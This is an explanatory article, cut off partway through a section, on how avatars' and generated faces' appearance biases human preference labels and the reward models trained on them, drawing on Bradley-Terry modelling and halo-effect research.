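# Appearance bias in human preference labels for AI assistants, personas and avatars

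## What is a preference label, and when has appearance biased it?

Developers often train and rank AI systems using human comparisons. An evaluator picks the best of two or more outputs, or ranks them, and the choice goes into a dataset as a preference label. Many of these outputs now include a human likeness, such as a generated portrait, a talking avatar or a face beside an assistant's answers. Its appearance can change the choice even when the evaluator was asked about something else, such as whether the answer was correct. This effect is appearance bias, and it is related to what psychologists call the halo effect, in which one good impression, such as beauty, raises judgments of unrelated qualities.

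Appearance bias in preference labels matters because developers train models on those labels. A survey reader can discount a slight preference for attractive faces, but a model trained on the same answers may apply that preference when scoring millions of images, and people who use the scores rarely see the raters or the question they answered. Researchers have good evidence of this for generated portraits but much less for assistants with faces, and a good part of the method comes from work on plain text.

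### From a choice to a trained system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters, who may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users, rank several outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters have judged the same outputs, the developers combine their answers, perhaps by majority. Third, they fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score meant to predict what raters would choose. Fourth, they adjust the original system so that its outputs score higher. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the reward model and train on the labels directly, so a skew in the labels affects the system even more directly.

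Developers collect preference labels because they cannot write down precisely what people want from an AI system. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for what people want. Judging an output is also easier than producing one. For example, most people can say which of two poems is better even if they couldn't write the better one.

The screens raters use vary a good deal. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows an eight-point scale without ties from Anthropic's early work, a pairwise vote with ties from the public site Chatbot Arena, and the pick-one-of-several screen that is usual for image generators. Almost everyone then reduces the result to a pair, with one output marked as chosen and the other as rejected. This discards the reason for the choice, so a rater who chose an output for its argument leaves the same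 record as one who chose it for its face.

Developers use reward models at nearly every stage of image generation. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how they filter images with these models, fine-tune generators against them, and compare generators by their scores. They can also improve a single image by leaving the generator's parameters fixed and repeatedly adjusting the starting noise in the direction that raises the score. Fine-tuning a generator and adjusting one image in this way are both preference optimisation, and both push the output towards whatever scores highly.

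### The Bradley-Terry model with an appearance term

A reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = logistic(score of A − score of B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When outputs A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. To fit the model, a developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

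This formula has one slot for everything that sways a rater. To see what looks do, split the slot in two:

P(A over B) = logistic(s × quality gap + b × appearance gap)

Each gap is A's value minus B's. Quality means the target quality, the property that the question is about. b measures how strongly appearance influences raters' choices, and is zero when appearance makes no difference. s measures how well raters can tell good from bad, and is zero when they can't.

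Take s = 1 and suppose A is better by 0.4. If the two look equally good, A wins about 60% of the time. If B has the better-looking face and the appearance term is worth 0.6 in its favour, the sum inside the brackets is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and A wins only about 45% of the time. A majority vote then tends to go to the worse output. Hiring more raters makes things worse, because every extra vote has the same bias and the wrong result looks more certain.

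Appearance can also change s. If a body makes every movement fault visible, s might rise to 2, and A would win 69% of the time when looks are equal. If the body hides faults, s might fall to 0.5, which would reduce A's win rate to 55%. Such a change in s cannot put B ahead by itself, but it affects how strongly b must favor B to put B ahead. With s = 2 and b favoring B by the same 0.6, A would still win 55% of the time.

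As good systems get closer in quality, the quality term shrinks but the appearance term does not, so appearance has relatively more influence on the label. If A's lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1, with s back at 1 and the same faces, A's share drops from 45% to 38%.

The 0.6 is invented. For a sense of scale, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of the same form, with extra terms for formatting, to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. A lead of one standard deviation in the use of bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, or about 0.17 on the scale of the worked example. The effect of a face may be larger or smaller.

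Statisticians have long used extra terms of this sort. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a version of Bradley-Terry for baseball with a term for home advantage, and another for unpleasant sounds with terms for roughness and sharpness. The algebra is much the same, but playing at home is not part of how good a team is, while roughness may well be part of what makes a sound unpleasant. Analysts have to work out which situation they are in from the question they are studying, because they can't determine it by fitting the model.

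In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who run the site, adjusted for style by adding answer length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to its ranking model. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The three researchers acknowledged that the choice of confounders is partly a matter of interpretation, and that length may be correlated with real quality. The site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Zilinskas and colleagues are more cautious and recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. Their full adjustment, which also covered length and vocabulary, moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. Adjusting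 for appearance could also overcorrect if, for example, the better image generator drew more attractive people.

Developers normally train a reward model on labels like these to give a single score, with no separate term for appearance. If the labels follow the formula with the appearance term, and the reward model has access to the picture, then the best-fitting score is s × quality + b × appearance. More data would not remove the bias, because even a perfect fit would contain it. A generator trained against that score can raise it by producing a prettier face as well as by producing a better picture.

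A reward model that processes only text can't see faces, so the effect of appearance bias on it depends on how faces were paired with answers. If raters saw each answer next to a face, and the better face went to A or B at random, A would win 73% of the time with the better face and 45% with the worse one. That averages to 59%, close to the unbiased 60%. But if one company's assistant always had the better face, the reward model would learn to favor whatever was distinctive about that assistant's writing.

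### Bias relative to a target quality

Appearance bias is a change in labels caused by an appearance cue while the target quality stays the same. An appearance cue is any visible feature of the person shown, such as attractiveness, apparent age, gender, ethnicity, clothing or degree of realism. A higher win rate for good-looking outputs is not enough to show appearance bias, because those outputs might also be better. The bias can go in either direction and have any motive, so raters who mark down a glamorous avatar because they distrust glamour also have an appearance bias. The definition covers changes in s as well as a non-zero b, since both alter the labels without any change in target quality.

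Everything then hangs on what the target quality is, and that differs from task to task.

Suppose a rater has to say which of two written answers about a medicine dose is more accurate, and each answer has a face beside it. The faces don't affect whether the dose is right, so if swapping them while keeping the words the same systematically changes the labels, that change is appearance bias. This is in principle the clearest case, though there is little direct evidence on it. Bias is harder to identify when the question is vaguer, such as which assistant seems more trustworthy, because the face is arguably part of the assistant.

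Gestures are harder to separate from appearance because they can't be seen without some kind of body, so there is no appearance-free version to compare with. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the same motion data on different avatars. Raters thought identical gestures matched the speech better when the avatar's lips moved and its eyes blinked than when its face was frozen, which is an effect of b. The body also affected s. In silent side-by-side comparisons of human-recorded and computer-generated motion, raters who saw a photorealistic avatar favoured the recorded motion more strongly than raters who saw a stick figure. b can't explain this difference, because both clips in a pair used the same body and the appearance gap was therefore zero.

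Du and colleagues recommend using the photorealistic body, with the face blurred, to compare motion generators because it separates good motion from bad most clearly. That seems right for this purpose, but someone building a cartoon museum guide needs to know how the motion looks on the cartoon, so the fit between body and movement is part of the quality being judged.

In a generated portrait, the face is itself the output, but its fidelity (freedom from blur, warped ears and similar flaws) is separate from its beauty, since a generator can render a plain face as faithfully as an attractive one. A preference for attractive faces in answers to a question about fidelity is therefore appearance bias, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports one. However, most of the big image datasets were not collected by asking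 about fidelity alone. Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images, asked users to click the image they personally preferred, so a user who chose the prettier face was following the instruction. Raters for the HPD datasets had to weigh personal aesthetic appeal together with image quality and the match to the prompt. ImageRewardDB's instructions came closest to a pure fidelity question, with the match to the text, high fidelity and harmlessness as the criteria.

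When a companion app asks users which character they would most like to look at, appearance is the quality being judged, so a preference for the handsome character is an accurate answer. The same choices would be biased labels if the app's developer used them to judge which character gives better advice.

### Can a preference be mistaken?

The companion case invites the general objection that liking the picture with the prettier face can't be a mistake, because liking makes no claim about the world. On this view, a developer who corrects the preference is overruling people in the name of serving them. Coyne's account gives this view some support, since it holds that a rater who is asked only which output they prefer need not be giving evidence about anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also grants that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since one user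 wants detail that another finds tiresome.

In a similar debate in economics, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises a common response to the finding that people's choices shift with context, which is to look for the stable preferences of a rational agent hidden inside each person. The same criticism applies to preference labels. If we remove the b term and call the remainder what the rater really preferred, we are describing a rater who couldn't see, although every rater in the study could.

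The reply is that developers seldom want the liking for its own sake. They use it as evidence that an answer is accurate, a gesture is natural, or an image is free of faults, and even a sincere preference can be misleading evidence. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) makes the corresponding point about well-being. False beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, so satisfying a preference is not the same as making someone better off. The reply does not need the eyeless rater either, because whether a dose is correct does not depend on anyone's preferences, even purified ones.

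How far this applies depends on the rater's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. First, a rater may apply the developers' own judgment to cases they have no time for. A choice influenced by the face is then wrong if the developers would not have made it, and they are free to overrule it. Second, a rater may give evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. A choice influenced by the face is poor evidence about a medicine dose but good evidence about which faces people like. Third, a representative group of raters may have the authority to settle a matter on which reasonable people disagree and which no independent standard decides. The objector's case is strongest here, but the group's verdict must still be a reasonable view of the quality it was asked about. A panel with authority over what counts as helpful could not judge beauty instead.

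Naturalness of movement is hard to assign to one of these roles, because people's impressions are the only way to measure it. But when raters score the same movement differently on two bodies, the difference cannot reflect the movement alone.

Labels may also not always measure a real preference, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, they found that one rater scored the same exchange, a hello and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. They still accept that picking A over B in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference, which a developer can defensibly train on. But they object to training on variation that tracks features a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation.

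Their data contain no faces, and the objector disputes whether a face belongs on that list, so the argument cannot settle the matter. It is still a warning that repeated questions expose an inconsistent rater but miss one who consistently misinterprets the criterion, for example by always counting beauty as image quality.

The objection therefore holds for some uses of a label but not others, and the same label can be used in both ways. Pick-a-Pic's users reported which images they liked, and their clicks record that accurately. Developers then trained the reward model PickScore on those clicks. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe how the field uses such models to evaluate and tune image generators, assuming that a higher score means better performance. If there is a mistake, it is in this later use of the clicks rather than in the raters' choices.

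Mannering and colleagues propose fixing this with a rule that a reward model's scores should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt explicitly asks for it. The person who writes the prompt would then make the decision instead of the rater, which seems right. But a prompt that doesn't mention looks is ambiguous. Someone who types "a photo of a woman in a café" may not care how she looks, or may assume that she will be pretty.

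## How does rating AI outputs differ from judging people?

For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how beauty sways people's judgments of each other. Experiments on AI outputs with faces are recent and few. Applying the older findings to generated portraits is often reasonable, since the rater looks at a picture of a face much as the participants in those experiments did. Applying them to an assistant's answers shown with a face is riskier, because the rater is supposed to judge the words, and the person in the picture did not write them.

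### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. According to *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), he thought people could not keep their overall feeling about a person out of their ratings of that person's separate qualities.

The best-known experiment on beauty came half a century later, in *What Is Beautiful Is Good* (Dion, Berscheid and Walster, 1972). Students looked at photographs of people who differed in attractiveness and judged each person's personality and prospects in life. According to InThinking, a site of teaching materials, the students were 30 men and 30 women from an American university. They credited the attractive people with more socially desirable personalities and expected them to do better in most areas of adult life, such as job prestige and personal happiness. This did not depend on whether the student and the person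 pictured were of the same sex. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, Dion (1990) thought that most people, if asked, would have said that you can't judge a book by its cover and denied judging anyone this way.

These students had only a photograph, so they were guessing about things they could not see. Nisbett and Wilson regard this as a weak form of the halo effect. In the strong form, an overall impression changes someone's judgment of a thing they can examine for themselves. A rater comparing two written answers can read both in full, so only the strong form could distort a label for a quality such as clarity. The weak form applies when the rater can't tell whether an answer is true.

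Landy and Sigall's 1974 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is the classic study closest to rating an assistant with a face. Male students judged an essay supposedly written by either an attractive or an unattractive woman. They rated it substantially higher when the supposed writer was attractive, especially if the essay was poor, even though they could read the whole text. If the same holds for assistants, an attractive face would raise the ratings of worse answers most. But the students thought the woman had written the essay, and a user who knows how a chatbot works has no such reason to connect the face with the words.

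Nisbett and Wilson's experiment tested whether people notice the halo effect in themselves. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian psychology teacher who had a noticeable accent. Half the students saw him give warm answers, for example that class discussion was stimulating. The other half saw him give cold ones, for example that weekly quizzes were necessary because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, average liking for the teacher was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one.

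The students also rated the man's looks, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. To check that he had not smiled more in one version, the researchers showed both videos without sound to another 34 students. These students rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in the two versions, so the difference came from what he said.

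When the researchers asked 34 of the original students whether liking the teacher had influenced these ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these things had put them off, when roughly the opposite had happened. In interviews afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. A developer therefore cannot find out by asking raters whether faces affect their preference labels.

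The halo effect in this experiment ran from personality to looks, not the reverse. Researchers studying AI assistants could therefore mistake the direction of influence. If users who rate an assistant's answers highly also call its face attractive, the answers may have improved their opinion of the face. Nisbett and Wilson add that such a correlation can arise with no influence in either direction. A football player may like hearty manners and brawn, while a drama student likes wit and a lean look. If brawny people tend to be hearty and lean people witty, both students will seem to show a halo effect. To rule this out, a researcher has to change either the answers or the face and hold the other fixed.

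### Which judgments beauty affects

Beauty raises some judgments more than others. Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues (1991) combined the results of many experiments on the attractiveness stereotype in a meta-analysis and found a moderate average effect, with large variation between studies. The effect was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence, and near zero for integrity and concern for others.

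By this account, a handsome avatar should seem more sociable than a plain one, somewhat cleverer, and hardly more honest. The claim about honesty is disputed. Klebl and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beauty Goes Down to the Core* that beauty particularly influences how people judge moral traits in first impressions. Resolving this dispute would be useful because AI developers often care whether an answer is honest or harmless.

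The largest single experiment here is *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used photographs of 462 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity, and made a second version of each with a popular beauty filter. Then 2,748 participants each rated ten images on seven-point scales. Nobody saw the same person in both versions, and the researchers did not mention the filter. This design is close to what a test of appearance bias needs, because the two images in each pair show the same person. The match is imperfect because such filters also remove wrinkles and reshape features, which can change how old someone looks.

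The filter raised the average attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01. It raised the median rating for 96% of the people and lowered it for none. Ratings of four other traits rose too. The lines that Gulati and colleagues fitted to the data imply average increases of about 0.7 points for both sociability and happiness, 0.5 for intelligence and 0.3 for trustworthiness. The traits fall in much the same order as in the meta-analysis, although the effect on trustworthiness is clearly above zero. Trustworthiness may not be the same as integrity, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

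Gulati and colleagues also found that beauty has diminishing returns for some traits. Among the original photographs, a face rated one point more attractive was rated 0.30 points more intelligent on average. Among the filtered photographs, the difference was 0.12 points. For sociability, the difference hardly changed, from 0.39 to 0.38. They suggest that beyond a certain level, more beauty adds little to how intelligent or trustworthy someone seems.

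AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, more proportional and more attractive than real ones, according to Scientific American, and this could matter a good deal for how people rate AI outputs. If every assistant already has an attractive face, making one more attractive may do little for how clever it seems but still make it seem friendlier. This needs testing before anyone relies on it, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect of beauty is linear, as the b term in the Bradley-Terry formula does.

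Participants also rated women as more attractive than men but less intelligent, and the gap in rated intelligence was wider among the filtered faces. The same appearance cue can therefore raise one rating and lower another, and a reward model trained on general preferences would learn some mixture of both effects.

Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats (2003), in *The Effects of Physical Attractiveness on Job-Related Outcomes*, pooled experiments on hiring and similar decisions. Attractive candidates scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than unattractive ones, and professionals showed as much bias as students. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an attractive candidate would outscore an otherwise equal unattractive one about 60% of the time. That corresponds to an appearance term of roughly 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with the invented 0.6 in the worked example and 0.17 for bold text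 on Compar:IA. This is only a rough guide, because such experiments typically compare people chosen to be attractive or unattractive, while two avatars from rival companies may both be pleasant to look at. The effect was also smaller in the more recent experiments.

*Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois et al., 2000), a set of eleven meta-analyses, found that people largely agree about who is attractive, so their tastes in faces would not cancel out across raters.

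Looks give raters little reason to judge a person favourably, since Feingold (1992), in *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think*, found mostly trivial correlations between attractiveness and people's measured traits. For an AI assistant, any correlation between an attractive face and good answers depends on who designs the faces. A well-funded company might have both the best model and the best artist, in which case an attractive face would be some evidence of a good answer, but this could change if competitors also hired good artists.

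### Beauty and the impression that a face is real

Raters of generated images often have to judge how realistic they look, a question that rarely comes up about people. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025), in *Too beautiful to be fake*, tested whether attractiveness affects this judgment. Their 150 participants first rated 109 faces for attractiveness and other qualities, seeing each for half a second. The researchers then told them that about half of the images were AI-generated, showed all the faces again, and asked them to judge each as real or fake. Every image was a photograph of a real person, but on average participants judged 44% of them to be fake.

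Men were more likely to judge a face real the more attractive they found it. Women were more likely to judge a face real if they found it either attractive or unattractive than if it fell in between. Both effects were small, with attractiveness accounting for about 2% of the variation in the judgments. The analysis covered only faces that matched the participant's sexual orientation, and 20 of the 109 faces were men's, so the result for women probably rests on few pictures.

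*Too beautiful to be fake*, by Makowski and colleagues, reports that people were less likely to judge faces in photographs as artificial when they found them attractive. It also cites an experiment by Tucciarelli and colleagues in which people judged artificial faces to be less real the more attractive they were. The two results may be compatible, because great beauty in generated images may go along with visible signs of artifice. Portrait labels concern generated images, so the result from photographs is not good evidence that raters will judge a more attractive generated portrait to be more realistic.

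People are poor judges of whether a face is real. Miller and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that participants judged White AI-generated faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes an experiment in which participants found faces from newer diffusion models less realistic than faces from an older type of generator, but rated them the most trustworthy. A developer who wants labels about realism should therefore ask about realism directly rather than infer it from ratings of trust.

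### How the tasks compare

The table compares the rater's task with three ways of judging people. The entries describe typical cases and are not measurements.

| | Hiring and promotion | Voting | First impressions in experiments | Preference labels for AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who will do the job well? | Who should hold office? | How clever, kind or happy does this person seem? | Which output is better, overall or on a stated criterion? |
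| Options in view | Often several for junior posts, one for promotions | Several | Usually one at a time | Usually two, sometimes one or many |
| Time | Hours or days | Anything from a glance to a whole campaign | Seconds or minutes | Seconds for a picture, longer for a long answer |
| Personal stake | The employer has to work with the result | The voter has to live with the result | Usually none | Little for paid raters, more for users who need the answer |
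| Is the target artificial? | No | No | No, unless the experimenter suggests it | Yes, and the rater usually knows |
| Whose taste counts? | The employer's | The voter's | The participant's | The rater's or the developer's, depending on the task |
| Reuse | One appointment | One election | One set of results | Many times, through a reward model |

Of the rows in the table, time is perhaps the least promising protection. Makowski and colleagues showed each face for half a second because earlier research had found that impressions are stable after about that long, and that longer viewing mostly adds confidence. Nisbett and Wilson's students had seven minutes with the Belgian teacher and still showed the halo effect. More time would help if raters spent it checking the answer, since that would raise s, their ability to tell good from bad, but it's hard to see how a longer look at the face would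 help.

A personal stake might make raters more careful, but it could also bias them. A user who has just received good news may feel warmly towards whatever delivered it, so experiments on AI managers have to separate the effect of the manager's face from the effect of a favourable decision.

Makowski and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave lower ratings for attractiveness or trustworthiness after hearing that faces were, or might be, AI-generated, in some cases even when the faces were real. If this knowledge lowers every output's rating by the same amount, the effect cancels out in a pairwise comparison. It would matter if the knowledge changed b, for instance because people stop drawing conclusions about character from a face they know someone designed. It would also matter if one of the two faces looked more artificial, since the penalty would then fall mostly on that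 face. These studies concern the average level of the ratings, so they don't show whether b changes.

### One at a time or side by side

Most preference labels come from comparing two outputs, whereas participants in the beauty experiments usually rated one face at a time. Psychologists call these joint and separate evaluation, and switching from one to the other can reverse a preference. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) gives an example from an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and is like new. People who see only one dictionary value the like-new one more, but people who see both prefer the one with more entries.

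Hsee (1996) explained such reversals with the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some attributes are harder than others to judge on their own. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they see one with 20,000. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to judge, so it gains much more weight than the cover, which was already easy to judge.

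*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews a similar experiment about hiring. Participants said what salary they would offer a programmer to work in a special language. One candidate had written 70 programs in it and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate was the less experienced one ($32,700 against $26,800). Those who saw both offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200).

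If a face works like the torn cover, pairwise labels should have less appearance bias than single ratings. People can judge a face at a glance, but they may need a comparison to judge the quality of an answer or the naturalness of a gesture. Placing two outputs side by side would then raise s and leave b about the same.

An experiment on gender in hiring seems to support this. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016), participants played employers choosing someone to do a maths or word-search task. They knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, and earned a dollar for each correct answer the person they chose had given in a second round. The candidates on offer had scored 9 or 10. Participants could instead take someone at random from a pool whose average first-round score was 10. Men and women did about equally well at both tasks.

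In the 2012 working-paper version, 65% of employers who saw a single candidate for the maths task accepted a man who had scored 9, but only 44% accepted a woman who had scored 10. Among those who saw both at once, 57% chose the woman and 3% the man. Over both tasks, employers who saw one candidate chose someone from the group that the stereotype favours (men for maths, women for words) 66% of the time. Employers who saw two candidates chose the one from the favoured group 32% of the time and the other 31% of the time, and the rest opted for a random candidate from the pool. Employers had money at stake in both conditions, but those who saw one candidate still went by gender.

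Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. Comparing candidates may move people from intuition to more careful reasoning, or it may give them more information, since a woman who outscores a man is evidence against the stereotype. The second explanation fits a control experiment in which employers saw one candidate's score from the round that would determine the employers' pay. The preference for the stereotypical gender disappeared, with 35% accepting the man for maths and 41% the woman. So the preference came from a mistaken belief about performance, which employers dropped when they had that score, rather than from a dislike of hiring women for maths.

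A preference for attractive faces may be harder to correct. If raters favour an attractive avatar because they believe good design goes with good engineering, better information about the answers should help, as it did for the employers. But if they just enjoy looking at it, there is no belief to correct, and a side-by-side view lets them choose the face they enjoy more.

The evaluability hypothesis can also predict more bias in pairs, if comparison makes appearance easier to judge but not the quality of the answers. Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction is better, for example that more entries are better than fewer. Raters of AI answers often don't know this. Someone who sees one answer recommending 5 mg of a medicine and another recommending 50 mg learns that the answers differ, but not which one is right. Yet a difference between two pleasant faces that would go unnoticed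 in separate ratings may be obvious when they appear together.

These predictions differ widely when applied to the earlier worked example, where A was the better output but won 45% of the time because B had the prettier face. A's win rate rises to 55% if side-by-side viewing doubles s and leaves the appearance term unchanged, but falls to 31% if it doubles the appearance term instead.

The closest evidence on looks favours the prediction that judging candidates together increases bias. Hosoda and colleagues found that attractiveness bias in job decisions was stronger in experiments where the same person judged both attractive and unattractive candidates than in those where each person judged only one kind. This is not a clean test of joint evaluation, because a participant can judge several candidates one at a time. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the result on gender applies to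 faces. Employers in the gender experiment read the word "male" or "female" on a short profile and saw no face.

This evidence suggests that comparing outputs in pairs helps raters judge qualities they can see, such as stiff movement or a warped ear, but may make them worse at judging facts they can't check.

Scoring outputs one at a time does not fully prevent raters from comparing them. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options in sequence remember the earlier ones and compare new ones with them. A rater who has already scored two hundred portraits that day is therefore doing something between separate and joint evaluation.

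### Raters' own views or a fixed standard

An employer who hires the wrong person has made a mistake by their own standards, but whether a rater has made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the label. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In descriptive labelling, the developer wants the raters' own views and treats the dataset as a detailed survey. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes down one standard and wants every rater to apply it, whatever they think of it. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either kind better, but they object that most datasets are neither, because the developers never chose between them.

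They illustrated the difference with 200 Twitter posts and 60 raters in three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
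| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The third group was asked an objective-sounding question, but its members agreed with one another no more than people who were reporting their feelings. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to rely on their own views.

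The same may well happen with images. A developer who asks raters which portrait has higher fidelity, without defining the term, may think of the labels as prescriptive while the raters answer according to taste. Guidelines that list specific flaws, such as blur, extra fingers and mismatched earrings, would give raters a standard other than taste. Researchers can test this by varying the wording of the instructions in portrait-ranking experiments.

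However, high agreement would not prove that the guidelines had worked. People largely agree about which faces are attractive, so twenty raters could all choose the prettier portrait and agree with one another while using the wrong criterion. Röttger and colleagues warn that implicit biases can survive explicit guidance. They cite work by Sap and colleagues on hate speech, in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in the labels without eliminating it.

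Descriptive labels are meant to capture the variety of raters' views, which creates a different problem. If one rater prefers the glamorous avatar and another the plain one, the developer can't tell from the labels whether their tastes differ or one of them misread the question. Taking a majority vote then discards that variety. Pick-a-Pic is descriptive in this sense, so its labels should reflect raters' preferences about appearance.

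### Which findings carry over

It is reasonable to expect that prettier faces in generated portraits will get higher ratings for other personal qualities, and that the effect will be larger for sociability than for trustworthiness. The images are similar to those in the older experiments, and Gulati and colleagues' filtered faces were already partly made by AI. But participants in those studies were rating people. A rater judging fidelity is rating a picture, so an appearance bias would mean that an attractive face makes the picture itself seem sharper. The older experiments didn't test for this, so Mannering and colleagues' result on fidelity adds to their findings.

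People lack insight into how they judge other people, and probably into how they rate every kind of AI output. Raters of avatars can make the same mistake as the students who misjudged the influence of a teacher's manner. Developers should therefore give little weight to raters' sincere denials that appearance influenced them, and test for its influence by changing the avatar's face and comparing the ratings.

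The sizes of appearance effects found when people judge other people don't carry over to ratings of AI outputs, because they depend on how much the faces differ, how attractive they are and what other information the rater has. All of these differ between a job application and a chatbot comparison.

Whether appearance bias affects ratings of AI assistants with faces still needs direct testing. Landy and Sigall's essay experiment makes the effect plausible, but their students believed that the woman in the photograph had written the essay. A test would have to keep the answers fixed, vary the faces and tell raters plainly that the face belongs to a program. It should also show some raters one answer at a time and others two together, because research on joint evaluation gives equally good reasons to expect the bias to shrink or grow when raters compare answers in pairs.

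## Does an assistant's face change how its answers and decisions are rated?

Researchers have given different faces to AI managers, job interviewers, health assistants and companion chatbots. In several of these experiments, the face or the clothes shown with it changed people's ratings. Most of the effects were modest, and they weren't all in the same direction. Participants used rating scales to report their trust in the AI and their general impressions of it. These ratings are not preference labels, and the researchers did not collect them to train a model.

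### An AI manager in words and in pictures

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports the largest experiments, in which 2,505 people played a short online game. Players worked in teams of three to pick out a robber from five similar cartoon characters. The researchers told them that an AI manager would judge their performance and give the best player a £0.50 bonus, but the winner was chosen at random, so no manager made better decisions than another.

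Afterwards, the players rated their manager from 0 to 10 on competence, trustworthiness, fairness, suitability as a leader, suitability as a teammate, and whether they would work in such a team again.

In the first experiment, 1,157 players only read about the manager. The text called the manager "she" or "he", or gave no gender. Some players read that the manager was a strong problem solver who took initiative, and others read that the manager sometimes struggled with complex problems and preferred guidance. Gender made no significant difference to any of the six ratings. The description of competence mattered a little, mainly to players who had not won, who rated the manager described as competent higher on all six points.

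In the second experiment, 1,348 players saw a face but read no description. Han and colleagues made the faces by reverse correlation, a technique for showing how people imagine a type of person. A computer adds random visual noise to a single base face to produce pairs of slightly different versions, and people choose the version that better fits a phrase such as "high-competence female". Averaging the chosen images over many trials cancels much of the noise and leaves the features that people tended to pick.

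In this case, 152 people made the choices, which covered each combination of gender (male or female) and competence (high or low). The researchers then blended the male and female faces to make gender-ambiguous ones. Another 226 people rated the results, and on average they rated the female faces as more feminine than the male ones and the high-competence faces as more competent than the low-competence ones.

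Players rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and more trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, with ambiguous faces in between. The face's gender had no significant effect on the other four ratings. After setting aside the variation explained by other factors, it explained roughly 0.9% of the remaining variation in competence ratings and 0.6% in trust ratings (partial eta squared of 0.009 and 0.006).

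Winning the bonus had a larger effect on the ratings, about seven times as large for competence (partial eta squared = 0.059) and twelve times as large for trust (0.072). A developer who collected ratings like these would mostly learn which users got the outcome they wanted.

The direction of the gender effect was unexpected. Han and colleagues had predicted a bias against female managers, based on research on human leaders. They thought a description of competence might reduce this bias. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with the same game, in which Cui and Yasseri found that people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision.

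### Did the faces cause the difference?

The design of Han and colleagues' study does not strongly support their conclusion that faces prompt gendered judgments that text does not, or their conclusion that people pay less attention to competence once they can see a face.

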